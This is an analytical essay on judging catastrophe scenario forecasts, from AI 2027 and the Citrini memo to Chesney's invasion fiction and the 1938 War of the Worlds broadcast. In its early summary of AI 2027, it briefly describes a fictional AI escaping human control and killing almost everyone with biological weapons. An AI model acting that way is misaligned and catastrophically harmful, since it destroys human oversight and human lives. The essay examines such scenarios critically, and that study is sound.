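# Scenario forecasts of technological catastrophe and how readers judge their credibility

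## What a scenario forecast is and what judging one involves

A scenario forecast of technological catastrophe is a story about the future that its authors offer as a serious guide to what a technology may do. It usually has dates, named actors and a chain of events that ends in disaster. Writers have used the form since the 1870s, first for invasion and later for nuclear war, famine and computers, and its best-known recent examples concern artificial intelligence (AI). How far a reader should rely on such a story depends on what exactly its authors claim and how much of its persuasiveness comes from the way it is told.

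*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it builds increasingly capable AI systems. The story begins in mid-2025 and has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against a Chinese rival, and in mid-2030 an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. In the other, the company slows down and humanity survives.

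Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is an investment memo about an imagined economic disaster. Its heading shows the real date, 22 February 2026, crossed out beside 30 June 2028. The narrator reports that US unemployment has reached 10.2% and that the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. In the scenario, the crash happens because AI works well. Firms replace office workers with it, the workers spend less, and firms that are losing sales buy more AI to save money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, called the memo financial fiction and reported that it had gripped Wall Street.

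*AI 2027* and the Citrini memo are both scenarios, meaning connected accounts of how events might unfold from now to some future state. Planners have argued over the word for decades, and in *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) tried to settle its meaning by counting the words in existing definitions. They searched the scenario-planning literature for sentences that begin "a scenario is" or "scenarios are" and kept 77 definitions. "Future" was the most common term, with 85 uses. "Possible" appeared 26 times and "plausible" 19 times, while "probable" was not among the 26 most common terms. The definition they assembled describes a scenario as a possible and plausible story about the future, shaped by forces outside the planner's control, and one of a set of different alternatives. By that standard, *AI 2027* barely amounts to a set because it has only two endings, and the Citrini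 memo is a single story.

A future history is a scenario told as if by someone looking back on the events. The Citrini memo fits this definition fully. *AI 2027* fits it more loosely because it mostly uses the present tense.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability and date. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, distinguishes forecasts from scenarios. Its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) described forecasts as indicating the outcomes considered most likely, and scenarios as alternative images of the future with no likelihood attached. Kokotajlo and colleagues combine the two, calling their work "a research-backed AI scenario forecast".

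A resolvable prediction has a date and a criterion, so that people who disagree about it can later agree whether it came true. The *Footnotes* to the scenario contain several, for example that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, by mid-2025. "AI agents will impress people" is not resolvable because it has neither a date nor a criterion. When events happen in roughly the order a scenario described but at a different speed, a pace multiplier measures the difference. It is the actual speed of progress divided by the speed in the scenario, so 1 means on schedule. If a step takes eighteen months and the scenario allowed twelve, the multiplier is 12/18, or about 0.67.

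### Three kinds of claim

Forecasters who write a catastrophe scenario may claim that the events will probably happen, that they could happen, or that readers should act to prevent them. Planners have separate methods for similar aims. Spaniol and Rowland note that the most prominent school of scenario planning judges rigour by plausibility, while other schools work from probable or preferred futures.

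A claim that something will probably happen needs evidence about how often comparable events have occurred, how fast the relevant trends have moved, and how well the same forecasters did last time. In quantitative risk analysis, the formal version of this work, the analyst lists what can go wrong, estimates how likely each case is and how bad it would be, and gives evidence for each number.

Kokotajlo and colleagues mainly make this kind of claim, since they state their goal as "predictive accuracy". They also say their evidence is weaker after 2026. Through 2026, they rely on straight-line extrapolation of computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI begins to speed up AI research in their scenario, and they think the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster than written, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

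"Probably" also needs care, because even the most likely year for an event can be unlikely. According to the *Footnotes*, the story shows roughly the authors' mode, the single most likely date, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). Their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2035. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance of being the year, 2028 15%, and 2029 and 2030 10% each, and spreads the remaining 45% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass one half until 2030, and the forecaster thinks it 80% likely that a story set in 2027 is too early.

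A claim that something could happen needs a mechanism in which every step is possible. Citrini Research called its memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and said that it was exploring a neglected risk. The mechanism is a loop in which falling demand fails to slow spending on AI. Citrini gives the example of a company that cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs fall by $15 million even though its AI budget quadruples. A critic of this kind of claim looks for a step that would fail. Citrini addresses one objection, that new technology has long created more jobs than it destroyed, by arguing that AI can do the new jobs too. If that argument is wrong, the new jobs would stop the loop early.

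A low probability does not refute a claim that something is possible. *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter in the OTexts forecasting textbook, explains that most forecasting methods aim at a likely outcome, whereas each scenario-based forecast may have a low probability. But an author who has shown only that a disaster could happen is not justified in saying that it will.

A claim that readers should act needs evidence that the remedy would work. Suppose a flood has a 1% chance each year of destroying a house worth £300,000. The expected loss is £3,000 a year. A barrier that halves the risk saves £1,500 a year, so it is worth buying at £500 a year even though the flood will almost certainly not come this year. The owner mostly needs to know whether the barrier works. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it calls "a recommendation,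 not a prediction". In the story the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they do so partly through slower research, more openness from AI companies and a wider spread of power among companies and countries. Better trend data pointing to 2030 would strengthen the case for doing something, but would not show whether two rival governments could enforce a ten-year delay.

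A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Fear appeals are hard to score as forecasts because, if readers heed one and the disaster never happens, that outcome is equally consistent with a successful warning and a groundless one. In the *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and colleagues deny mixing prediction with recommendation and add that they hope the events they depict do not happen.

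Other forecasts mix these kinds of claim. The Citrini memo opens with a disclaimer of prediction and narrates the collapse as settled fact for thousands of words. It then addresses the reader of February 2026, expressing certainty that some of these events will not occur, equal certainty that machine intelligence will keep accelerating, and hope that society still has time "to be proactive". Evidence for any one of these three claims does little to support the other two.

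### Probability, plausibility and credibility

People often use these words for one another, and a good deal of confusion about scenarios follows from that.

A probability is a number that measures how likely an event is. It should rain on about three in ten of the days for which a weather service forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and anyone can check this by recording the forecasts and the weather.

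Plausibility is how well a story fits what a reader already believes about how the world works. If a colleague arrives late and blames a signal failure, the excuse is plausible to anyone who uses that railway line, whether or not it is true. True claims can also seem implausible. In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even, which most people find hard to believe when they first hear it. Spaniol and Rowland quote the planner Kees van der Heijden, for whom scenarios come from "causal rather than probabilistic thinking". A chain of causes that makes sense at every step makes a story plausible but does not show how probable it is.

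Credibility is a reader's willingness to rely on a text, which depends on its author, form and source as well as its content. Most people will trust a pharmacist's advice about a rash more than the same advice from a stranger. The front page of *AI 2027* gives readers similar reasons to trust the scenario. It introduces one author as a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and another as first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, an American research institute. It also includes a recommendation from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A forecasting record is relevant to how probable the scenario is, though a record on short-range questions may not carry over to questions about the fate of humanity. Bengio's recommendation is less relevant to its probability than it may seem, since he praises the scenario for raising important questions and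 adds that "nobody has a crystal ball".

### The conjunction rule

Detail pulls plausibility and probability apart. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called the conjunction rule perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability. Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Two events, A and B, can't be more likely to happen together than A is to happen at all, because every future in which both happen is also a future in which A happens. Let A be "unemployment in the United States passes 10% by mid-2028" and B be "the stock market falls by more than a third by then". Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures, and suppose that A happens in 50 of them and B happens in 20 of those 50. Then P(A) is 50/1,000, or 5%, and P(A and B) is 20/1,000, or 2%. If the market crashed in every future with high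 unemployment, the two probabilities would be equal.

Readers easily accept this arithmetic but forget it while reading a scenario. A story in which a crash leads to unemployment can seem more probable than the claim that unemployment will rise, because the crash seems to explain the unemployment. Judging a detailed story more probable than a less detailed claim that it contains is the conjunction fallacy. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* notes that adding detail to a prediction can make an event seem more plausible even as it makes the event less probable. A scenario with dozens of linked events is therefore very unlikely to come true as written, however carefully it was prepared. Multiplying the probability estimates along the chain is one way to gauge how unlikely it is.

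Critics can push the rule too far. A story can't be more probable than a simpler claim inside it, but that does not establish how probable the simpler claim is. The chance that an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, after a sham treaty between America and China, is tiny. The chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe by some route is larger, because it includes every route, even those nobody has written down. Mocking the details of *AI 2027* therefore does not settle how likely such a catastrophe is. Defenders who say the details were never the point still need evidence for the broader claim.

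Detail is still useful because it makes a forecast easier to check. Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and argue that concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right. A vague prediction is more probable than a precise one partly because more outcomes would satisfy it.

### Devices of the form

Catastrophe scenarios from different periods share a few literary devices. Two terms help describe the effects these devices might have. Narrative transportation is a reader's absorption in a story, which psychologists measure by questionnaire and have linked to changes in belief. Psychological closeness is how near a risk feels to the reader's own life. The effects listed in the right-hand column are possible but need testing.

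| Device | How the two examples use it | What it might do to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking narrator | Citrini Research writes a "post-mortem" from June 2028. *AI 2027* slips into hindsight once, at the end of 2027, to remark that humans had probably just lost their last chance of control. | It might make an open question feel closed, and so discourage argument. |
| Exact dates | The memo dates a Mastercard earnings headline to 29 April 2027. In *AI 2027* the year 2027 unfolds month by month. | They might make a guess feel like a record. |
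| Real places and institutions | The memo uses DoorDash, Zendesk and the Federal Reserve. OpenBrain is invented, but its Chinese rival builds at Tianwan, a real nuclear power plant. | They might increase psychological closeness, especially for someone who works at one of them. |
| Invented documents | The memo prints headlines from the future under the names of Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times. | They might borrow the trust that a reader gives to the real publisher. |
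| Charts and figures | The PDF edition by Kokotajlo and colleagues has a small chart at the head of each chapter. A panel of metrics on the website puts OpenBrain's 2026 revenue at $35 billion. | They might suggest that somebody measured what the authors estimated. |
| Footnotes | The *Footnotes* to the scenario hold test scores, chip counts and references to research. | They might signal scholarship even to a reader who never opens them. |

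The devices probably need to work together to absorb readers. They are older than AI. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compared the Citrini memo with the 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as live news.

None of these devices is dishonest in itself, and some help a careful reader. A date allows a later check, and a footnote can show where a number came from. But the devices can also separate the caution from the drama. *AI 2027* switches to monthly chapters at the point where it warns that uncertainty rises, so its dates become more precise just as the evidence weakens. Its authors expected general AI somewhat later than the story shows, and at first they said so in a footnote. In November 2025 they added this to the foreword to prevent misunderstandings.

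## 1871 to 1914: invasion stories written as history

Most of the devices in *AI 2027* and the Citrini memo already appear in *The Battle of Dorking*, a story that the Edinburgh monthly *Blackwood's Magazine* printed in May 1871. Its author, anonymous at first, was Lieutenant-Colonel George Chesney, a British army engineer who had made his career in India and had never published fiction. Prussia and its German allies had just beaten France, until then the leading military power in Europe, and Britain was arguing about army reform. In February Chesney wrote to the magazine's owner, John Blackwood, that a tale of a successful invasion would be a useful way to show the country that its army needed reorganising. The historian I. F. Clarke, whose *Voices Prophesying War* (1966) is the standard history of such fiction, dates the modern form from this story. His *Before and After The Battle of Dorking*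 (1997) traces Chesney's method to two popular French novels about the Napoleonic Wars, in which an ordinary conscript looks back on great events.

### How Chesney told the defeat

Chesney's *The Battle of Dorking* (1871) opens with an old man talking to his grandchildren, who are about to emigrate. Fifty years earlier, he worked in a London office and drilled with the Volunteers, Britain's part-time soldiers. He explains that the regular army was small and scattered. A rising in India had drawn off some of it, ten thousand men had gone to defend Canada against the United States, and nearly half of the rest was in Ireland. Much of the fleet was overseas. When a continental power annexed Holland and Denmark, the indignant British declared war. The enemy had planned for this and soon had some 200,000 men ready to embark.

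Britain sends the ships it can muster to stop them. The ships lay a telegraph cable as they go, so Londoners can follow the battle in special editions of the newspapers. Bulletins report that an ironclad has blown up and that the flagship seems to be sinking, before the messages stop. Torpedoes, which in 1871 also meant mines, have sunk every ship but one. The enemy lands in Sussex, breaks the British line on the hills at Dorking, south of London, and captures the country's only arsenal, at Woolwich. Britain pays a ransom and loses its empire.

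Chesney keeps his narrator in places that a middle-class reader would know. The narrator makes his last stand at Surbiton railway station, a mile from his own house. On the road home he recognises a prim government clerk from the morning train. The invaders have forced the clerk to hold a torch outside his own gate. Chesney keeps the enemy out of sight for most of the story while the British retreat, and Clarke considered this his most successful device. The narrator finally overhears enemy soldiers eating in a dying friend's house. They speak German, and one remarks that drill makes good soldiers, which was Chesney's own argument.

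The invasion succeeds only if five misfortunes coincide: the rising in India, the threat to Canada, the trouble in Ireland, the absence of the best ships and the success of a new weapon. If each had an even chance and none affected the others, all five would coincide one time in 32. But they might be connected, since an enemy could wait for one crisis and provoke another. Chesney's narrator says the best part of the fleet had been "decoyed" to the Dardanelles. Clarke nonetheless called its absence a fictional device. Chesney wanted to show that Britain needed a better army, and with the fleet at home the army would have had no invaders to fight.

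### The argument over whether it could happen

*The Times* attacked the story within days for starting a new panic and argued that the loss of the fleet was improbable. Chesney replied in an anonymous letter to *The Spectator* in June that "the question is surely not one of probability, but of possibility." If invasion was impossible, he wrote, the Volunteers had no purpose, and if it was possible, the country should pay for the "trifling insurance" of a protected capital and a second arsenal. This is a sound argument for cheap precautions, but deciding how much to spend requires an estimate of how likely invasion is.

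The Spectator's article *The Battle of Dorking* (1871) had already defended the naval part of the story on the grounds that the story's unnamed author had professional knowledge of torpedoes. The article added that nobody could rule out a secret foreign invention. That was true, but it applied equally to any weapon a novelist could imagine.

On 22 June *The Times* made a better objection: "One imaginary history is, as far as argument goes, as good as another." To prove it, the paper printed its own invasion story, *The Second Armada (A Chapter of Future History)*, which its editor had commissioned from the journalist Abraham Hayward. About twenty other replies appeared, along with a music-hall song in which the Volunteers win. Because each author could choose the winner, none of the stories was evidence about who would win a real war.

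The public preferred Chesney's version. Kirkwood (2012), in *The Impact of Fiction on Public Debate in Late Victorian Britain*, put sales of the sixpenny booklet at more than 80,000 copies in June and a further 30,000 in July. Translations appeared in at least six languages within months. William Gladstone, the Liberal prime minister, complained in a speech at Whitby that such follies made the British "ridiculous in the eyes of the whole world" and cost taxpayers ever larger sums. "Be on your guard against alarmism," he told his audience. In October he said, according to The Spectator, that he felt little more charity towards spreading panics than spreading smallpox. Gladstone had partly misunderstood Chesney, whose narrator says the army already "cost enough, and more than enough". Chesney repeated in his letter that the country needed better organisation, not a larger army.

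The most careful exchange came in 1872. In January, William Vernon Harcourt, a Liberal member of parliament, wrote to *The Times* that an invasion was impossible. In May he told the Royal United Service Institution, a London society where officers debated military questions, that Britain and France had used 680 transports to carry their armies to the Crimea in 1854. Captain Robert Horne, an army engineer, checked the official report and found that the true number was less than a quarter of that, which suggested that an invasion would be a good deal easier to organise than Harcourt had implied.

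Chesney's elder brother Charles, a well-known military historian, then attacked the logic of Harcourt's case. He wrote that for Britain to be safe at sea, the fleet had to exist, be manned, be all together and always be in the right place. If each of those four conditions held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold together only about two-thirds of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). The conjunction rule therefore applies to confident reassurances as well as to detailed disaster scenarios.

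Kirkwood judged that Harcourt lost the debate, and Harcourt plainly did lose on the military details. But neither side estimated how likely an invasion was. Harcourt came closest when he joked that he was much more afraid of being run over by a hansom cab than of being slaughtered by a German.

### What the story changed

Chesney changed publishing. Clarke (1997), in *Future-War Fiction*, estimated that writers in English, French and German produced at least four hundred stories of future war between 1871 and 1914. Army officers, naval historians and politicians wrote them to reach voters who would not read a pamphlet on defence. H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), the novel adapted for the 1938 radio broadcast, has the Martians land near Woking, in the same county as Dorking.

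Claims about the effect of Chesney's story on policy need more care. The Volunteer Force dated from 1859, and Chesney's narrator is a member of it. The American publisher George Haven Putnam was therefore wrong to write in 1915 that the story had been enough to bring the force into existence.

Kirkwood traced the army's large manoeuvres of September 1871 to Chesney's story. The army did deploy almost 33,000 men along the hills where Chesney had set his battle, four months after he published it. But the Prussian victories had given the generals an obvious reason to practise anyway, and the attacking infantry used a distinctively Prussian formation. The story may have influenced when or where the manoeuvres took place, but the dates alone can't separate its effect from that of the war that inspired it.

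By 1903 Britain had also built thirteen forts to protect London, three of them overlooking Chesney's fictional battlefield. Kirkwood acknowledged that nobody can trace forts finished three decades later directly to the story. He had better evidence that it affected debate, because members of parliament mentioned it by name. As late as 1877 the naval officer Lord Charles Beresford told the Commons that it was possible, though "not very probable", that an enemy would disable the fleet with torpedoes.

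Clarke thought the issue in 1871 was conscription. Chesney's narrator does end by blaming politicians who had rejected "the enforced arming of its manhood", but Chesney's letter to *The Spectator* asked for much less. The public soon lost interest. Sales of the story had collapsed by the end of September, and Parliament did not introduce conscription until 1916, during the First World War.

### Le Queux, the *Daily Mail* and the spy scare

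By the 1890s newspaper owners had begun to order invasion stories to sell papers. Alfred Harmsworth, later Lord Northcliffe, commissioned one for his weekly *Answers* from the thriller writer William Le Queux, who described a French and Russian attack. Published as a book, *The Great War in England in 1897* (1894) went through five editions in a month. In 1906 Harmsworth hired Le Queux again, this time to write *The Invasion of 1910* for the *Daily Mail*, with Germany as the enemy.

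Le Queux presented the new serial as a serious military study, saying he had toured the likely invasion country and taken expert advice. The naval writer H. W. Wilson wrote the chapters on the war at sea. Field Marshal Lord Roberts, a former head of the army who was campaigning for compulsory military training, helped with the plan and recommended the book in a letter printed at the front. According to the intelligence historian Christopher Andrew, Harmsworth then found that the Germans would march through too many villages where the *Mail* had few readers, so Le Queux sent them through larger towns. Roberts's help was therefore a weaker reason to trust the published route, which had been chosen partly to sell newspapers. Advertisements told readers which districts the enemy would reach next, and men dressed as Prussian soldiers sold the paper in London.

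Clarke reported that the book sold more than a million copies and was translated into twenty-seven languages. Invasion stories were by then common enough for P. G. Wodehouse to parody them in *The Swoop!* (1909), in which nine armies invade England at once.

Le Queux had some indirect influence on government. In *The Invasion of 1910*, German agents living in England prepare the way for the army, and in 1909 he followed it with *Spies of the Kaiser*, which he said was based on fact. Readers wrote to him about suspicious waiters, barbers and tourists. He passed reports on to his friend Colonel James Edmonds, who ran the War Office's small counter-espionage section. Edmonds used such reports as evidence before a 1909 government committee on foreign spying. The committee concluded that an extensive German spy network existed in Britain and recommended a Secret Service Bureau, which began work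 that October and later became MI5 and MI6.

In Andrew's account, Le Queux was one of several causes of the bureau. Britain was also in a naval race with Germany and had other reasons to want a secret service, notably that it knew little about German shipbuilding. The network that the committee feared did not exist. Germany had only a handful of agents in Britain, who mostly collected naval information. The stories had encouraged readers to send in sightings, which officials then treated as independent confirmation of the stories.

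Le Queux's choice of enemy is weak evidence of foresight. In 1894 he had predicted an attack by France and Russia, both of which were Britain's allies in 1914. Clarke explained that Chesney chose Germany in 1871 simply because no other power could then have attempted an invasion, and that British writers went back to France and Russia for much of the next thirty years. Readers who remember only the German invasions will overestimate the writers' foresight, and historians can reinforce that mistake. *Have academic studies of Victorian and Edwardian invasion literature significantly under represented the importance of Russia* (2020), a survey of 135 stories, observes that *Voices Prophesying War* gives much more space to Germany and France than to Russia.

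### Bloch's calculations

Jan Bloch, a Polish banker and railway financier in the Russian Empire, used statistics to forecast the same future. He spent about nine years studying every war since 1870, including the number of combatants, ammunition supply, rate of fire and casualty lists. *The Future of War* (1898) filled six volumes and 3,094 pages.

His military argument began with the rifle. If attackers need four minutes to cross the ground in front of a defended position, a defender who fires twice a minute can shoot at them eight times. With a magazine rifle that he fires twelve times a minute, he can shoot forty-eight times and over a longer range, and smokeless powder helps hide his position. If he is also standing in a trench, the attackers have little to shoot back at. Bloch concluded that armies would dig in, that frontal attacks would fail with terrible losses, and that the war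 would drag on until one side exhausted its resources.

Bloch also expected modern war to bring hunger, bankruptcy and revolution. Armies of millions would need more food, ammunition and transport than any government had ever managed, while conscription took workers from farms and factories and war cut off trade. In 1901 the journal of the Royal United Service Institution, where Harcourt had lectured on the danger of invasion, published Bloch's analysis of the ongoing war in South Africa.

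Bloch's political conclusion from all this was that a great war had become impossible, by which he meant suicidal. He wrote that any attempt to prove him wrong on a large scale would end in "a catastrophe which would destroy all existing political organizations". This conclusion is hard to score because both a lasting peace and a ruinous war would have been consistent with it. It was also a warning, since Bloch campaigned for peace and used his statistics to promote a cause as much as Chesney used his story.

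### How the forecasts had fared by 1918

In the early 1890s, a team led by Rear-Admiral Philip Colomb wrote *The Great War of 189-* for an illustrated magazine, telling the story through dated reports and telegrams from imaginary correspondents. The French artist Albert Robida wrote and illustrated *War in the Twentieth Century* (1883) as a comedy set in 1945.

| Work | What resembled the war of 1914 to 1918 | What did not |
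|---|---|---|
| Chesney, *The Battle of Dorking* | Mines and torpedoes threatened the largest warships. | Nobody invaded Britain, and its fleet kept control of the Channel. |
| Robida, *War in the Twentieth Century* | Armies used poison gas, bombers, flame-throwers and armoured vehicles. | Robida's hero treats the fighting as a string of adventures. |
| Colomb and others, *The Great War of 189-* | An attack on a prince in the Balkans set off a war between alliances. | Britain fights France and Russia, most battles last a day, and the war is over by Christmas. |
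| Le Queux, *The Invasion of 1910* | Britain fought Germany. | No German army landed, and no large spy network prepared the way. |
| Bloch, *The Future of War* | Firepower forced armies into trenches in the west, and the strain of war helped to bring down four empires. | Governments found the men, money and food to fight for more than four years, and armies moved again in 1918. |

Colomb's team largely predicted how the war would begin but was almost wholly wrong about the fighting. Clarke found the same failure in the stories of Anglo-German war that British and German authors wrote after 1900. None of them foresaw the kind of warfare that began in the autumn of 1914. The fictional form may partly explain this. According to the summary of an earlier article by Clarke in The Riddle of the Sands' *Essays & Journal Articles*, writers imagined wars as brief and spectacular, with a conspicuous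 part for the individual. Novelists need events and a hero, which are hard to find on a front line that barely moves for years. But many professionals who weren't writing fiction made the same mistake. An instructor at the US military academy at West Point wrote in 1901 that wars between civilised nations would be short.

Bloch predicted the fighting better than he predicted whether governments would go to war, because he could work from measurements of weapons. His figures on rates of fire limited what he could plausibly say about an infantry attack, whatever he hoped would happen. He had no comparable figures on how governments decide to go to war. In 1892 the French scientist Charles Richet had predicted, without statistics, that nations would draw back from weapons that could kill 300,000 men in a single battle. Bloch reached much the same hope after an enormous study. His evidence supported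 the claim that a great war would be ruinous, but he stretched it to claim that governments would therefore avoid one.

### Wells's atomic bombs

Wells published *The World Set Free* in 1914, a few months before the war. Clarke called it the most perceptive anticipation in future fiction and credited Wells with the term "atomic bomb". Wells had been reading Frederick Soddy, a chemist who worked on radioactivity. Radium gives off heat year after year, so scientists had concluded that atoms hold far more energy than the same weight of any explosive, but nobody knew how to release it quickly. In the novel, a scientist finds a way in 1933, and the great powers use the discovery in a war in the 1950s.

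Wells got most of the rest wrong. His airmen drop the bombs by hand, and each bomb goes on exploding for weeks, whereas a real one releases its energy in about a millionth of a second. His survivors are so appalled that they set up a world government and abolish war. In reality, the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. Wells was not a consistently good forecaster elsewhere, either. Clarke noted that Wells, while writing his book of predictions, *Anticipations*, in 1901, saw no connection between Germany's new navy and the chance of a great European war.

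Readers can learn even less from a correct detail than from a wrong one. In Robert Cromie's novel *The Crack of Doom* (1895), a mad scientist says that one grain of matter contains enough energy to lift 100,000 tons nearly two miles. Lifting that weight two miles takes about 3.2 trillion joules. By Einstein's equation E = mc², published ten years later, a grain of matter (about 0.065 grams) is equivalent to 5.8 trillion joules. Cromie was within a factor of two by luck, which no reader in 1895 could have known. He wrote before anyone had discovered radioactivity, and his explanation relied on turning matter into ether, a substance that does not exist.

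Wells's readers were better able to check his claims. In 1914 they could have confirmed his account of the energy in radium from Soddy's published work, though not whether anyone would learn to release it. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had read the novel, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and chemists in Berlin found in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split.

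## 1938 to 1940: the War of the Worlds broadcast and the first study of who believed it

At 8 p.m. on Sunday 30 October 1938, the American network CBS broadcast a radio version of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*. Orson Welles, a 23-year-old actor and director, performed it live in New York with his company, the Mercury Theatre. The next morning's newspapers reported that thousands of Americans had taken the Martian invasion for news and panicked. Within days, researchers at Princeton University began to study the listeners, in one of the earliest attempts to find out who believes a frightening story and why.

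### Bulletins from Grovers Mill

In *The Panic Broadcast*, Koch (1970) recalled that the producer John Houseman gave him Wells's book and six days to turn it into a script of news bulletins. Koch asked for another subject, but Welles refused. To choose a landing site, Koch shut his eyes and put a pencil down on a road map of New Jersey. It landed on Grovers Mill, a village close enough to Princeton that he could include an observatory and an astronomer.

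The play opens as a future history, with Welles as narrator looking back on a worldwide disaster in 1939, "the thirty-ninth year of the twentieth century". The actors then imitate an ordinary evening's radio, with a weather report and dance music from a hotel. An announcer interrupts the music with a bulletin from "Intercontinental Radio News" about explosions on Mars. A reporter interviews Professor Pierson of Princeton, who puts the odds against intelligent life on Mars at a thousand to one. Pierson's early doubts make him a more persuasive witness when a metal cylinder lands and he can't explain it. A General Smith later places two counties under martial law, and the Martians destroy the CBS building. The counties were real, but Koch invented the news agency, the professor and the general.

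*The Invasion from Mars* (Cantril, 1940) printed the full script, which also contained clues that it was fiction. The broadcast ended at nine, but an early bulletin described explosions seen as late as 9:20 p.m. The reporter and the professor covered eleven miles of country road in ten minutes. By Koch's own estimate, the Martians left their planet, landed and defeated the American army in forty-five minutes.

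*"Jitterbugs" and "Crack-pots"* (Potter, 2003) reports that CBS identified the programme as a drama four times. But the first break after the introduction came 38 minutes into the performance by Welles and his actors, when the Martians in the story had already devastated New Jersey. Listeners who missed the introduction could not go back to it the way a reader can turn back to a book's title page.

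Many listeners did miss the beginning. In its account of the Princeton findings, the radio trade magazine Broadcasting (1940) reported that 42% of the 920 listeners in a CBS survey said they had tuned in late, as did 61% in a later poll by George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion. In both surveys, latecomers were far more likely to have taken the play for news. Two-thirds of the latecomers in the CBS survey had been turning the dial with no particular programme in mind. A popular explanation is that latecomers switched from NBC's comedy show with the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen, which had nearly ten times the audience, when his first act ended.

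A smaller group heard the programme introduced as a play and still believed the bulletins. Most of them thought that CBS had interrupted the play with real news, as radio stations had often interrupted programmes a few weeks earlier, when Hitler was threatening Czechoslovakia. Psychologists later ran experiments on fiction labels.

### The Princeton study

Frank Stanton, a CBS executive, drove to his office during the broadcast and wrote a questionnaire. By the next morning, a firm that normally interviewed people for insurance companies was using it around the country. Stanton was also an associate director of the Princeton Radio Research Project, which the Rockefeller Foundation funded and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld ran. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) uses the foundation's archives to reconstruct what followed. Herta Herzog, a psychologist on the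 project, interviewed frightened listeners in November and wrote a memo about how people had tried to find out whether the invasion was real, which she called "checking up". A Rockefeller fund then granted the project $3,000 for a full study. Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist, published the results under his own name in 1940, crediting Herzog and her colleague Hazel Gaudet for their assistance.

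Cantril relied mainly on Stanton's survey, Gallup's poll, and long interviews with 135 people, more than 100 of whom the researchers already knew had been upset. He used the survey and poll to estimate how many people had believed the play, and the interviews to learn how they had reasoned.

Cantril estimated the size of the panic in three steps. He took six million as a conservative figure for the audience. In Gallup's poll, 28% of those who said they had listened had believed the broadcast was real news, which gives about 1.7 million people. Around 70% of these believers said it had frightened or disturbed them, which gives about 1.2 million.

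### Which checks worked

PsyBlog's *Invasion From Mars* describes how Cantril sorted listeners into four groups. The first group realized from the broadcast itself that it was a play. The second found this out by comparing the broadcast with outside information. The third tried to check but still believed in the invasion, and the fourth never checked.

The first group included some children who, according to *Radio*, Time's review of the book, recognised Welles's voice from his earlier role as the Shadow, the hero of a thriller series. People in the second group found another station or looked up the evening's programmes in a newspaper.

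The failed checks are more instructive. Police in Maplewood, New Jersey, reportedly told callers, "We know as much as you do. Keep your radio tuned in," which sent them back to the broadcast they were trying to check. Other people telephoned friends or went next door and found somebody as frightened as they were. Several looked out of the window, but a frightened listener could fit almost any view into the story. Antenna's *From Mercury to Mars* (2013) mentions one woman who reported people running down the street screaming and another who reported that her town had emptied at once.

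To check whether the broadcast was real, listeners needed a source independent of it. As Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Professor Hadley Cantril Studied Hysteria After 'War of the Worlds'* explains, turning the dial to another station worked better than calling friends, who might have been listening to the same programme. Edwardian officials also relied on sources that weren't independent when they treated spy sightings by Le Queux's readers as confirmation of his stories.

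The check also had to be one that would probably come out differently if the invasion were real. Suppose a listener fifty miles from Grovers Mill thinks the broadcast is equally likely to be news or fiction. She looks outside and sees a quiet street. The street would be quiet if the broadcast were a play, but it would also be quiet nine times out of ten during a real invasion fifty miles away. The odds in favour of a play rise only from even to 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%. If she turns the dial instead, she finds a comedian on NBC. NBC would carry on with comedy during a real invasion perhaps one time in twenty, so that check alone raises the odds from even to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

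Cantril called the capacity to make such checks critical ability, and linked it to education. Among people who at first took the play for news, those who had been to college were twice as likely to detect the fiction as those who had left after grade school. But one Princeton student believed everything because he thought it impossible that the authorities in the broadcast would lie. Cantril also thought that worry, low self-confidence, religious belief and other people's fear could stop listeners from using their critical ability. Interviewees said they believed the broadcast because they trusted radio, the speakers had prestige and they knew the places named. These reasons match several devices of the catastrophe scenario.

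### How large was the panic?

Historians have since rejected most of the story of mass panic. Socolow wrote in *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'* (2008) that nobody had traced a death or suicide to the broadcast, that emergency-room visits did not spike, and that *Life* magazine had staged its well-known picture of a farmer ready to shoot Martians. *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (Socolow and Pooley, 2013), published in Slate, called the supposed panic "so tiny as to be practically immeasurable".

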